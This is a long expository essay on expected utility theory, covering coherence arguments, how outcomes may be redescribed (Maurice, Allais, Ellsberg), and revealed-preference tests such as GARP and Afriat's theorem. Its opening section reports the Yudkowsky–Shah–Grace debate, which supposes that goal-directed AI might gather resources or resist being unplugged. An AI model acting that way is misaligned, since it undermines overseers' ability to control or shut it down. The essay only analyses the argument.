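The general recipe became important in a dispute over what advanced artificial intelligence will be like. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* repeats Steve Omohundro's example of an agent that prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes its time on taxi rides. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would prevent this. Such *coherence arguments* are meant to show that an agent that does not waste what it values must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people further concluded that a sufficiently intelligent system will pursue goals in the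 ordinary sense, for example by gathering resources that would help it reach them.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the further conclusion. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to histories with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Yet it pursues no goal in the ordinary sense, and it would not gather resources or try to stop anyone from unplugging it. Every possible system maximises the expectation of some utility function, but only some systems pursue goals, so the fact that a system maximises expected utility cannot imply that it pursues a goal.

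Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the idea with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris, then pays to fly home, and ends up where she started with less money. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris. The robot might likewise want a particular series of events that leaves it where it started.

Yudkowsky replied that this misses how the argument works in practice. People usually train an artificial agent by grading the outcomes it reaches, so an agent that goes in circles will get poor grades, and natural selection has a similar effect on animals. This is a good reason to expect artificial agents to pursue outcomes. But it relies on a fact about how people train them, and Shah had claimed only that the mathematics was not enough without such a fact.

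Another critic objected that the recipe works less well when we specify everything an agent *would* do. Shah conceded that the requirement to maximise expected utility is not empty in that case. A policy already covers situations that never arise, so the difficulty comes specifically from choices among the same outcomes in different combinations. Suppose an agent would choose history h₁ over h₂, h₂ over h₃, and h₃ over h₁. No utility function over these histories fits all three choices. An interpreter could still fit them by making the offer part of the outcome, so that h₁ offered against h₂ differs from h₁ offered against h₃. But this changes what the agent was choosing between, and an observer who keeps the outcomes fixed can find real inconsistencies. Shah did not think his concession rescued the argument he was attacking, because its only premise was that a system is intelligent, and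 nobody can work out from that alone how the system would choose between histories.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could in principle be coherent, but denies that this makes coherence arguments irrelevant to how systems will behave. The recipe shows only that considerations of coherence never rule out a behaviour completely. They may still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Her main reason is that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a system actually has. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it first had for $5. An outside observer could say that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually prefers its user to have a better membership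 and more money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to do so, and its behaviour will change too.

Grace also guesses that the change will usually leave a creature wanting much the same things as before and pursuing them more effectively, because it wastes less. For example, a creature that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. She thinks this hypothesis is plausible but doesn't know how strong the pressure to change is. She notes that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the Allais choices.

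Grace's reply relies on a mentalist reading of preference, because it requires a fact about what the program wants that its purchases do not settle. To show that there can be such facts, she compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. The cars behave the same way for now, but probably won't for long. However, she also suggests that whether something inside a system is a preference depends on its tendency to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is close to the dispositional reading, so someone who accepts only behavioural evidence could agree with much of her reply, as long as the evidence includes what the program would do when offered other deals.

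Shah replied that he meant only that intelligence alone does not guarantee that a system has any goals. He had never meant to deny that a system with some goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. The recipe settles his claim about intelligence, and Grace agrees that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences.

### The loss of prediction

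Because the recipe works for any behaviour, an observer can write down the utility function only after he knows the behaviour. To decide which of the robot's histories get a 1, he needs a list of its twitches, and the resulting utility function contains no information beyond that list.

If the observer knows only part of the stranger's behaviour, too many utility functions fit it. Suppose she has taken the closed box today and will face the same problem tomorrow. One function assigns 1 to histories in which she takes the closed box on both days. Another assigns 1 to histories in which she takes it today and both boxes tomorrow. Both fit today's choice equally well, and so does a function for every other way she might go on. He can't use that choice to decide among them, so he has learned nothing about what she will do tomorrow.

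In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) makes the same point with a series of trades. An agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. We can avoid any contradiction by including the time of each trade in the description of its outcome. The agent then prefers a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. But these preferences don't determine how the agent would respond to a fourth offer, because its outcomes would have a new date.

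Bales concludes that we learn nothing about how a system will behave from knowing only that it will act as if maximising expected utility. The claim becomes informative only if we restrict the utility functions and probabilities that we may attribute to the system. For artificial agents, he suggests that current training methods might provide evidence for a restriction, or that successful agents might tend to have fairly simple utility functions. Either way, the observer has to know something about the agent before fitting utilities to its choices.

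The preferences in the cake and Allais cases tell us more about what the person should choose in other situations. The guest who loses 5 points for taking the largest slice should take the second-largest from a plate of four, and he should take the larger of two slices if he is sure that nobody will ever know. The Allais utilities also apply to gambles that the person has not yet faced. Suppose B in the first choice still has a 10% chance of 500 million francs, but its chance of nothing falls from 1% to 0.5% and its chance of 100 million rises from 89% to 89.5%. Its expected utility is then 0.12 + 0.895 − 0.01 = 1.005, which is higher than the utility of 1 for a certain 100 million, so she should now take the gamble.

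She may refuse. The observer can then conclude that he was wrong about how much she minds regret, and try other numbers. He can also divide the outcomes again, perhaps by assuming that she finds getting nothing worse after a 0.5% risk than after a 1% risk. If he does this after every failed prediction, he will never have to admit a mistake, but each outcome will eventually be a whole history and he won't be able to predict anything. Philosophers have therefore proposed limits on when an observer may count two outcomes as different.

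## Limiting how outcomes may be described

If an observer may count any two outcomes as different, nobody's choices will violate transitivity. Several philosophers have therefore proposed conditions that a difference must meet before it counts. Such a condition is hard to state without also deciding which preferences people may have.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome invented the standard example, a man called Maurice. Between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers to stay at home. Between Rome and mountaineering, he prefers Rome. Between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering. If ">" means that he prefers what is on the left, his preferences run in a circle:

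home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts the explanation Maurice might give. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward. He doesn't have this worry if the alternative was Rome. So he sees two outcomes where the observer saw one:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

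This ranking is consistent and the explanation is believable, but the method would work just as well without the explanation. The observer can include the alternative in the description of every option, which gives six outcomes, and then apply the recipe for whole histories by assigning 1 to the three outcomes that Maurice chooses and 0 to the rest.

Transitivity still applies to the finer outcomes, but it no longer restricts what Maurice does. He ranks "home instead of Rome" above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must rank "home instead of Rome" above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home counts as "home instead of mountaineering". Broome calls preferences that a person could act on *practical* preferences, and transitivity allows any pattern of these if outcomes can be redescribed without limit.

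### When a difference counts

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, quotes a similar principle from Johan Gustafsson (2022), which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between having one for certain and having the other for certain. The two principles could differ only where a person may rationally decline to compare two outcomes but may not rationally prefer either to the other.

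Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's principle. It may mean only that a preference fits the person's other attitudes, in which case the polite guest's dislike of taking the largest slice is enough to count the outcomes as different. Or it may mean that the preference is justified. The observer then has to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution. Decision theorists mostly avoid such questions.

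James Dreier objected to Broome's principle in 1996, arguing that a reason Maurice could have had doesn't make him rational if he didn't have it. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about how the two options are related. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences form a circle, or had noticed and did not care, they would be irrational. Buchak turned this idea into a principle, on which outcomes differ if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. She found another principle in the work of Philip Pettit, on which outcomes differ if and only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the two principles are separate, since wanting the property is usually why the agent has the preference.

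We can compare the proposals by imagining three men who make exactly the same choices.

| | Broome and Gustafsson | Dreier |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice dreads looking like a coward | Two ways of staying at home, if the dread is reasonable. No circle. | Two ways of staying at home. No circle. |
| Maurice has no interest in what else was on offer | Two ways of staying at home, because he could reasonably have cared. The choices alone show no circle. | One way of staying at home. His preferences run in a circle. |
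| Maurice hates staying at home when an option beginning with "M" was on offer, for no further reason | One way of staying at home. His preferences run in a circle. | Two ways of staying at home. No circle. |

The second man is a problem for Broome and Gustafsson because he is muddled, but their principles allow an observer to excuse his choices by attributing to him a concern he lacks. To find the muddle, the observer also has to know that the man is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. The two sides disagree more deeply about the third man. He is doing what he wants, and whether we call him inconsistent depends on whether a strange desire can affect what counts as an outcome.

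Mamou argues that Dreier's test also goes wrong. On Mamou's reading, the test is whether Maurice, imagining an impossible choice, would prefer home instead of Rome to mountaineering. Mamou describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She may well prefer mountaineering to home instead of Rome, and so fail the test, although her preferences seem sensible. Another woman, Alanis, differs only in that she happens to prefer home instead of Rome to mountaineering, so she passes because of a preference that has nothing to do with her circle of preferences.

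The obvious amendment is to split whichever option the person sees in two ways. For Mauricette this is Rome:

Rome instead of mountaineering > mountaineering > home > Rome instead of home

Mamou considers a wider test of this kind and objects that people would have to examine all such impossible comparisons before they could claim to be rational. Someone who wanted to prove that her preferences are consistent would have a lot of work to do. But her preferences can be consistent without proof, just as beliefs can be consistent before a logician has checked them.

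It is harder to find out what people's actual preferences are. Baccelli and Mongin think asking people works for the guest and the cake. In the Allais case, a woman might say she turned down the gamble because she would have regretted it. We couldn't tell from this whether she treats "nothing, after giving up a certainty" as a distinct outcome, since anticipated regret could affect her choices in other ways. They still think actual preferences are the best available standard. Where asking is impractical, they would let the observer assume that the agent has whatever attitude makes sense of the choices.

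### Outcomes that contain the whole gamble

Suppose the woman in the Allais case feels no regret but dislikes gambles with a wide spread of prizes. Regret is something she would feel if she drew ball 11, but the spread is a feature of the gamble and is the same whichever ball she draws. To include the spread, the observer has to describe each prize as, for example, "100 million francs, from a gamble that could have paid 500 million or nothing". In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak calls this a global redescription and objects that allowing it without limit would make expected utility theory trivial.

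If every outcome mentions the entire gamble, no two gambles have an outcome in common. We can then fit any ranking of four gambles by giving every outcome of the best gamble a utility of 4, every outcome of the next a utility of 3, and so on down to 1. The best gamble has an expected utility of 4 whatever the probabilities, because all its outcomes have a utility of 4. The same reasoning applies to the other gambles, so their expected utilities match the original ranking regardless of the prizes or their chances.

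Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* explains a related problem with including the available alternatives in the description of each outcome. Representation theorems require the same outcome to appear in many different lotteries. For example, we measured the utility of a trip to Bangkok by varying the chances in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. This works only if Cardiff is the same prize at any odds, because otherwise we have no fixed prize to compare Bangkok with.

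Dreier's principle does not prevent this, because it allows a global redescription whenever the agent really does care about the gamble as a whole. Buchak concludes that some reasonable preferences do not maximise expected utility under any acceptable description. (Whether this calls for a different decision rule is a separate question.)

### Broome's argument against the moderate Humean

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the problem of redescription to attack moderate Humeanism, a popular view of rationality. A *Humean*, in his sense, believes that no preference can be irrational on its own. An *extreme* Humean believes only this, while a *moderate* Humean adds that people cannot rationally hold certain preferences together. Some of these combinations involve means and ends, such as preferring act B to act A when you prefer A's result and don't care about the acts in themselves.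 Others break a consistency condition such as transitivity. Most people who accept both decision theory and the arationality claim are moderate Humeans.

Broome's argument, which Mamou reconstructs in slightly different steps, runs as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. If any difference between outcomes may count, transitivity allows every pattern of practical preferences.
3. So if transitivity is to restrict practical preferences, there must be a limit. Either some differences do not make two outcomes distinct, or the outcomes are distinct but rationality requires indifference between them.
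4. Either limit implies that certain preferences are irrational on their own, such as the third Maurice's preference about the letter M.
5. A Humean cannot accept that any preference is irrational on its own.
6. So a moderate Humean must allow every pattern of practical preferences. She has to become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

The two limits in the third step have the same effect in practice. If staying home instead of going to Rome and staying home instead of going mountaineering are one outcome, Maurice's preferences form a circle. If they are two outcomes but he must be indifferent between them, his preferences still form a circle. Broome leaves open whether Maurice's own worry about cowardice is a good enough reason to distinguish the two ways of staying home.

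Dreier's idea suggests where a moderate Humean can resist. She can agree that for every pattern of practical preferences, some possible person could hold it rationally, but it doesn't follow that everyone who holds it is rational. If Maurice doesn't care what else was on offer, he is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and given this indifference his other preferences are inconsistent. They maximise the expectation of some utility function, but not of his own. The Humean can say this without criticising any single preference.

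But this reply relies on a preference that no choice could reveal. A mentalist can accept such preferences, since Maurice may have an attitude to the two ways of staying at home even though nobody can make him choose between them. A behaviourist, who thinks that preferences are dispositions to choose, cannot give this reply. Broome's argument therefore seems to succeed only against Humeans who are also behaviourists.

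Mamou instead argues that a Humean, who regards no single preference as irrational, need not reject limits on how outcomes are described. In his view, decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about, and determines which preferences are consistent given that description. Maurice is irrational if "home, Rome, mountaineering" is a complete list of outcomes, but not if the list needs two ways of staying at home. He cannot claim that both lists are complete, but decision theory doesn't determine which one is. Moderate Humeanism is a view about preferences among outcomes that have already been described, so it leaves open whether there are limits on the description itself.

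Mamou illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the wording changes, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 people will die. The numbers are the same in both versions, but we can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that "being saved" and "not dying" are the same outcome to them.

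Mamou wants a separate theory to select the description of an outcome before decision theory is applied, and he admits that an argument against Humeans might succeed at that earlier stage. This concedes a good deal to Broome. If the separate theory includes in the description whatever the agent cares about, it gives Dreier's answer. If it includes only what is worth caring about, it gives Broome's answer, which a Humean has to reject.

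### Wedgwood's internal critique

Broome argues that Humeans cannot give consistency conditions any force. Wedgwood argues that preferences, as Humeans have to understand them, need not meet those conditions even in a perfectly rational person. Wedgwood calls the theory that rational choices maximise expected utility *neo-Humean*, because it measures options by the agent's own preferences. He calls his critique of the theory internal because he asks whether preferences can be measured in the way it needs, rather than why they should have any authority over us.

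If preferring something means liking it more, Wedgwood thinks a rational person's preferences need not form a ranking. You may like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. You then like seeing him more than staying in in one respect, and less in another. Such mixed feelings are normal and not irrational, but they don't rank the two options.

Perhaps a preference is a kind of choice. To allow for ties, Wedgwood says that you prefer A to B if, given that you count at least one of them as eligible, you would count only A. In an example he takes from Broome, someone is deciding between a career in the army and one in the church. Neither seems better, so both are eligible. If a second army post is added that pays $500 more, it rules out the original post but not the church. On this definition, the person prefers the church to the original post when there are three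 options, but has no preference between them when there are two. No fixed utilities can produce both results. The observer could describe each career as a different outcome in each situation, but that leads to the difficulty with representation theorems.

The remaining possibility is that to prefer A is to judge it better. Suppose you are 51% confident that A is better by 1 unit of goodness and 49% confident that B is better by 100. You think A is more likely to be better, but you should choose B, because A's expected goodness minus B's is 0.51 · 1 − 0.49 · 100 = −48.49. We could instead say that you prefer whichever option has more *expected* goodness. Such preferences are transitive and meet the other consistency conditions. But then your beliefs about what is good determine what you should choose, and the theory no longer needs preference or utility. Wedgwood accepts this result and calls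 his own theory neo-Aristotelian. On this theory, agents should maximise expected "choiceworthiness", a kind of goodness that may depend on which options are available.

The careers example is less damaging to Humeans than it looks, because they can say that the person has no preference between the church and the original army post in either situation. When the better-paid post is available, the original post is ineligible because the person prefers the better-paid one, and the church is eligible because the person prefers neither post to it. Wedgwood himself describes a version of expected utility theory that works this way, using a set of utility functions where a single function would be too precise. The problem arises only if we define preference by eligibility. A functionalist such as Dietrich or List would not do so, and would not agree that preferences have to be states that everyday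 psychology already recognises. Wedgwood insists that they do because he wants a theory of what we ordinarily praise as reasonable or blame as unreasonable, so his critique is strongest against Humeans who want the same kind of theory.

### Baccelli and Mongin's test

Baccelli and Mongin think that redescription has worse faults, which have gone unnoticed in the debate about which differences count. However few redescriptions are allowed, one can still be trivial if it satisfies a condition only by making it inapplicable. The polite guest's choices, for example, satisfy property α only because it no longer applies to them. Baccelli and Mongin would like a redescription to show that the condition *requires* the puzzling choice. Redescriptions can also be incomplete. In the Allais case, the usual one adds regret only when ball 11 is drawn, but someone who takes the certain 100 million and then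 draws ball 5 has missed out on 500 million, and may regret that too. Redescriptions are also isolated from decision theory, because their proponents rarely use its detailed theories of regret, disappointment and social norms.

They therefore propose developing each redescription with the best available theory of whatever it mentions, and checking whether it still serves its purpose.

For the guest, Baccelli and Mongin use a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm forbids some of the options. Here the norm forbids taking the largest slice, so it permits the small and medium slices on the plate of three but only the small slice on the plate of two. We can restate property α in terms of permitted options. The guest satisfies this version, but only because the medium slice he took from the first plate is not permitted on the second, so the condition doesn't apply. For the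 woman who turns down tea after her host offers her cocaine, they use another theory of Bossert's, which treats the original invitation as uncertain, since it might lead to tea in a house with drugs or in one without. The offer of cocaine removes the uncertainty, so the second invitation is a different option from the first. Both redescriptions are now complete and connected to existing theory, but they are still trivial. Baccelli and Mongin count this as a partial success.

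This approach works less well in the Allais case. In regret theory, the person compares what she got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. If the utilities of winning nothing, 100 million francs and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 1.2, option A can cause a regret of at most 0.2, on balls 1–10, while option B can cause a regret of 1, on ball 11. Someone who wants to minimise her greatest possible regret takes A. But these figures are the same in both of Allais's choices, so she takes A both times, and the puzzling pattern does not appear.

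Disappointment differs from regret because the person compares what she got with what her own gamble led her to expect. Option B has an average payout of 139 million in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so getting nothing is much more disappointing in the first. Baccelli and Mongin say that an agent who looks only at the worst result of each option will then make both of Allais's choices. This appears to be a slip, because in the second choice A's worst result falls 11 million short of its average and B's falls 50 million short, so the agent would take A again. An agent who instead weighs the results by their probabilities can make both choices. If a shortfall of 139 million lowers utility by 2 units and the smaller shortfalls barely lower it, the expected utilities are nearly the same as in the earlier calculation with regret, and they favour A in the first choice and B in the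 second.

Baccelli and Mongin object that a theory with this result violates the condition that a column shared by both options should not matter, so we can keep the condition or explain the choices, but not both. This is true if outcomes are sums of money. But someone who redescribes the outcomes can answer that getting nothing with a large disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing with a small one, and that the condition holds for outcomes described this way. The theory then fails by becoming trivial again, not through the contradiction they describe.

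They are kinder to redescription in a case that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In their simplified version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. A person makes two choices between bets on the colour of a single ball:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| First choice: bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
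| Second choice: bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Second choice: bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg favoured red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, because the chances of winning these bets are known. But if someone with these preferences bets on whatever she thinks more likely, her first choice means that she thinks red more likely than black. Her second means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so she thinks black more likely than red. As in the Allais case, the two choices differ only in a column where both options pay the same.

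The solution separates two things that she doesn't know, the colours of the balls and which ball she will draw. Suppose that each ball is equally likely to come up, and that each of the two unknown balls is independently as likely to be black as yellow. Her chance of winning then depends on what is in the urn:

| | Both black (probability 1/4) | One of each (1/2) | Both yellow (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
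| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

*Second-order expected utility* theories apply a curved function to the chance of winning in each column, then average the results across the columns. If the function is a square root, red scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while red or yellow scores 0.80 and black or yellow 0.82. The theory therefore implies both of Ellsberg's choices rather than merely allowing them.

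Baccelli and Mongin regard this as the most successful of their cases. But they stress that it leaves the dollar outcomes unchanged and redescribes the states and the bets. It also departs from ordinary expected utility, which would average the chances without first taking square roots. So it gives little support to the idea that redescribing outcomes is enough. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) discusses Richard Bradley, who largely endorses redescription and applies it in his own way to Ellsberg's case.

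### Schwarz's case for no limits

Schwarz thinks there should be no substantial limits on how we describe outcomes. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but a woman prefers x anyway. She chooses x when she can have either, and will pay to get it. Under Broome's and Gustafsson's principles, x and y are the same outcome, so her utility function must give them the same utility. She then fails to maximise expected utility when she pays for x. Schwarz finds this a poor description of her mistake, because she is doing what she should given what she wants. If anything is wrong, it is her preference for x over y.

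This seems right about the third Maurice. His choices serve his aims, and if we think it is silly to care about the letter M, we should criticise that concern directly. An observer who treats the two outcomes as one would wrongly accuse him of inconsistency, and telling him to make his choices consistent would be bad advice.

Schwarz also rejects the charge that redescription is unsystematic. Every version of expected utility theory needs an account of what outcomes are, and he sees no reason to start from money or slices of cake. We could take an outcome to be everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. This general rule guarantees that the outcome includes everything the agent cares about.

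Schwarz suspects that much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict what consumers will buy, so they assign utilities to goods and expect these to stay the same from one purchase to the next. Philosophers like him want a general account of how to act on one's information and goals, whatever they are. Such an account should not by itself rule out any behaviour, because someone's sole aim might be to behave in that way. If Schwarz wanted predictions, he would keep the rule of maximising expected utility and restrict what agents may care about. Mongin and Baccelli called this approach "utterly unpractical" for regret, and Schwarz allows that they may be right.

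Each position has drawbacks. Broome and Gustafsson have a transitivity condition that some choices violate, but nobody can apply it without first judging which preferences are reasonable. People who disagree about that therefore can't use consistency as a neutral test. Schwarz keeps the two questions separate, but then an observer who has only a record of choices can't show that anyone is inconsistent. And a Humean who agrees with him about the third Maurice cannot criticise that Maurice at all, because she holds that his desire isn't irrational either.

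Someone interpreting behaviour does better to allow any description of an outcome but demand good evidence that it fits. The collector who paid $30 to get his own painting back may value a painting he has won back more than one he never gave up. The observer shouldn't rule this out by definition, or assume it because it would make the trades consistent. He can find out whether the collector boasts about the recovery or is annoyed about the money, and whether he would pay again. Once the observer has established what the collector cares about, he can ask whether the trades are consistent.

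## Testing whether the choices are consistent

Once an observer has decided which outcomes count as the same, he may find that no stable preferences of the kind he has in mind could produce an agent's choices. Economists have developed this test most fully for shopping, because they often know what a buyer bought, what it cost and what else she could have afforded.

### Comparing purchases

Suppose rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2. A shopper spends $10 on five kilos of beans. A week later the prices have swapped, and she spends $10 on five kilos of rice. With rice listed first, her choices are (0, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 0) at prices (2, 1).

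| | Cost of (0, 5) | Cost of (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1, 2) | $10 (bought) | $5 |
| Week 2, prices (2, 1) | $5 | $10 (bought) |

In week 1 she could have had the rice and kept $5 to buy more food. If she always prefers more food to less, she must prefer the beans to the rice. By the same reasoning, her purchase in week 2 means she prefers the rice to the beans.

Economists say that bundle A is *revealed preferred* to bundle B if the buyer chose A when B cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if B cost less. The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which goes back to Samuelson, is that no two different bundles are each revealed preferred to the other, and the shopper's choices violate it.

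Because the weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, it can miss a longer circle. Imagine someone who buys one dish a day in a canteen:

| | Soup | Curry | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, buys soup | $10 | $9 | $12 |
| Tuesday, buys curry | $12 | $10 | $9 |
| Wednesday, buys pie | $9 | $12 | $10 |

No two days conflict. On Monday he took soup over curry, and on Tuesday soup cost more than he spent. But he took soup over curry, curry over pie, and pie over soup, each time paying a dollar more than he had to. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out circles of any length. Let pᵗ be the prices at purchase t and xᵗ the bundle bought, so that pᵗ · xᵗ is what it cost. Then

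xᵗ R xˢ if pᵗ · xᵗ ≥ pᵗ · xˢ

xᵗ P xˢ if pᵗ · xᵗ > pᵗ · xˢ

GARP rules out any chain x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ in which xᴷ P x¹. It allows cycles in which each bundle cost the same as the next at the prices when it was chosen, since a buyer may like them all equally.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity will satisfy GARP, because a forbidden chain would give some bundle a higher utility than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous utility function that rises with quantity and according to which each purchase was the best the buyer could do with the money she spent.

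Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that works by finding two numbers for each purchase. One, uᵗ, is the utility of the bundle. The other, λᵗ, must be positive, and we can think of it as the value of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases, the numbers have to satisfy

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ)

For the shopper, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 5λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

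Suppose she had instead spent her $10 in week 2 on ten kilos of beans. The conditions become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 10λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 5λ₂, and u₁ = 0, u₂ = 5 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both. For r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, the proof then supplies the utility function

U(r, b) = the smaller of r + 2b − 10 and 2r + b − 5

In week 1 she can afford only bundles with r + 2b ≤ 10, so none has a utility above 0, and five kilos of beans has exactly 0. In week 2 she can afford only bundles with 2r + b ≤ 10, so none has a utility above 5, and ten kilos of beans has exactly 5.

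The test depends on the assumption that more is better, which rules out a constant utility function. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, such a function fits every possible list of purchases, just as total indifference fits any act.

Passing the test doesn't identify the buyer's preferences either. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, imagine a subject who always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 1. An experimenter offers him pairs of fractions from this range, but never 0 or 1. After any finite number of choices, some preference that ranks 0 above 1 still fits all his choices. More data brings the experimenter closer to the true preference only if the experimenter assumes something about it in advance, for instance that it never ranks a smaller number above a larger one.

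The whole test runs as follows:

1. Decide which goods count as the same from one purchase to the next.
2. At the prices of each purchase, work out what every other purchased bundle would have cost.
3. Draw an arrow from the bundle bought to each bundle that cost no more, and mark the arrow if that bundle cost less.
4. Look for a circle of arrows with at least one marked. If there is one, no preferences on which more is better fit all the purchases.
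5. If there is a circle, measure how serious it is.
6. Find out how often random purchases from the same budgets would pass.

### How serious a breach is

The usual measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. We multiply what the buyer spent on each occasion by a number e between 0 and 1, and count another bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than this reduced sum. The index is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. The shopper spent $10 each time when the other bundle cost $5, so her purchases conflict whenever e is above 0.5. At e = 0.5 the other bundle cost exactly the reduced sum each time, so she might be indifferent between the two. Her index is therefore 0.5, and the index for the man in the canteen is 0.9.

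We can also state the loss in dollars. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, imagine a trader who supplies a buyer with everything she wants but times his own purchases to spend less. In week 1 he could sell the shopper five kilos of beans from stock for $10 and buy five kilos of rice for $5. In week 2 he could sell her the rice for $10 and replace the beans for $5. His stock would be back where it started and he would have made $10, half of what she spent. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader can make this way equals the least the buyer could have overspent under any utility function, if the utilities of her purchases add up over time.

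This standard is stricter than GARP. Someone who buys one loaf in a week when bread costs $1, and three the next week when it costs $2, satisfies GARP, because three loaves would have cost more than the $1 she spent in the first week. But a trader could make $2 by buying three loaves in the first week and one in the second, and selling her the loaves she wants each week at that week's price. She may have bought more in the second week because she had more money or more guests.

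The shopper's breach disappears if the observer treats the same food in different weeks as different goods. No shop sold her week 2 rice in week 1, so he has no arrows to draw. A utility function that counts only kilos of beans in week 1 and kilos of rice in week 2 fits both purchases. As with any redescription, he needs evidence that the difference mattered to her, such as a recipe she was cooking that week.

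### How easily random choices pass

Suppose the shopper had picked at random, with every way of spending her $10 equally likely. She fails only if she could have afforded each week's bundle in the other week. In week 1 she can buy up to ten kilos of rice, and she could afford her bundle in week 2 only if it contains at most 3⅓ kilos, which has a probability of 1/3. The same is true of beans in week 2, so the probability that she fails is 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. A shopper with no preferences would therefore pass eight times in nine. If her income had changed but prices had not, she could not have failed.

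In 1962, Gary Becker discussed consumers who choose at random from their budgets. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), Stephen Bronars built on this in 1987 by working out how often a consistency test would detect such consumers. Researchers now often report this figure, called the test's *power*, which varies greatly between tests. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), an experiment on whether people consider related decisions together or one at a time, random choices would pass one consistency test 43% of the time and another about 0.05% of the time. Allowing two errors raises these pass rates to 59% and 1.4%. A consistent record therefore means little until we know how many varied chances the agent had to be inconsistent.

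### A large experiment with budgets

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. In each round, the subject divided one budget between points in two accounts, and the relative price of the points changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts, each equally likely, and the subject received €0.25 for every point in that account.

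The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove every breach. In an earlier laboratory experiment of the same design, 93 students and staff at Berkeley faced 50 budgets each and averaged 0.954. In the Dutch sample, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger people, and those with low incomes scored about 3 points lower than those with high incomes.

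Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. A score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed a household's finances was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. Controlling for past income hardly changed the result. This is a correlation, but it makes it harder to blame the breaches on a strange task on a screen.

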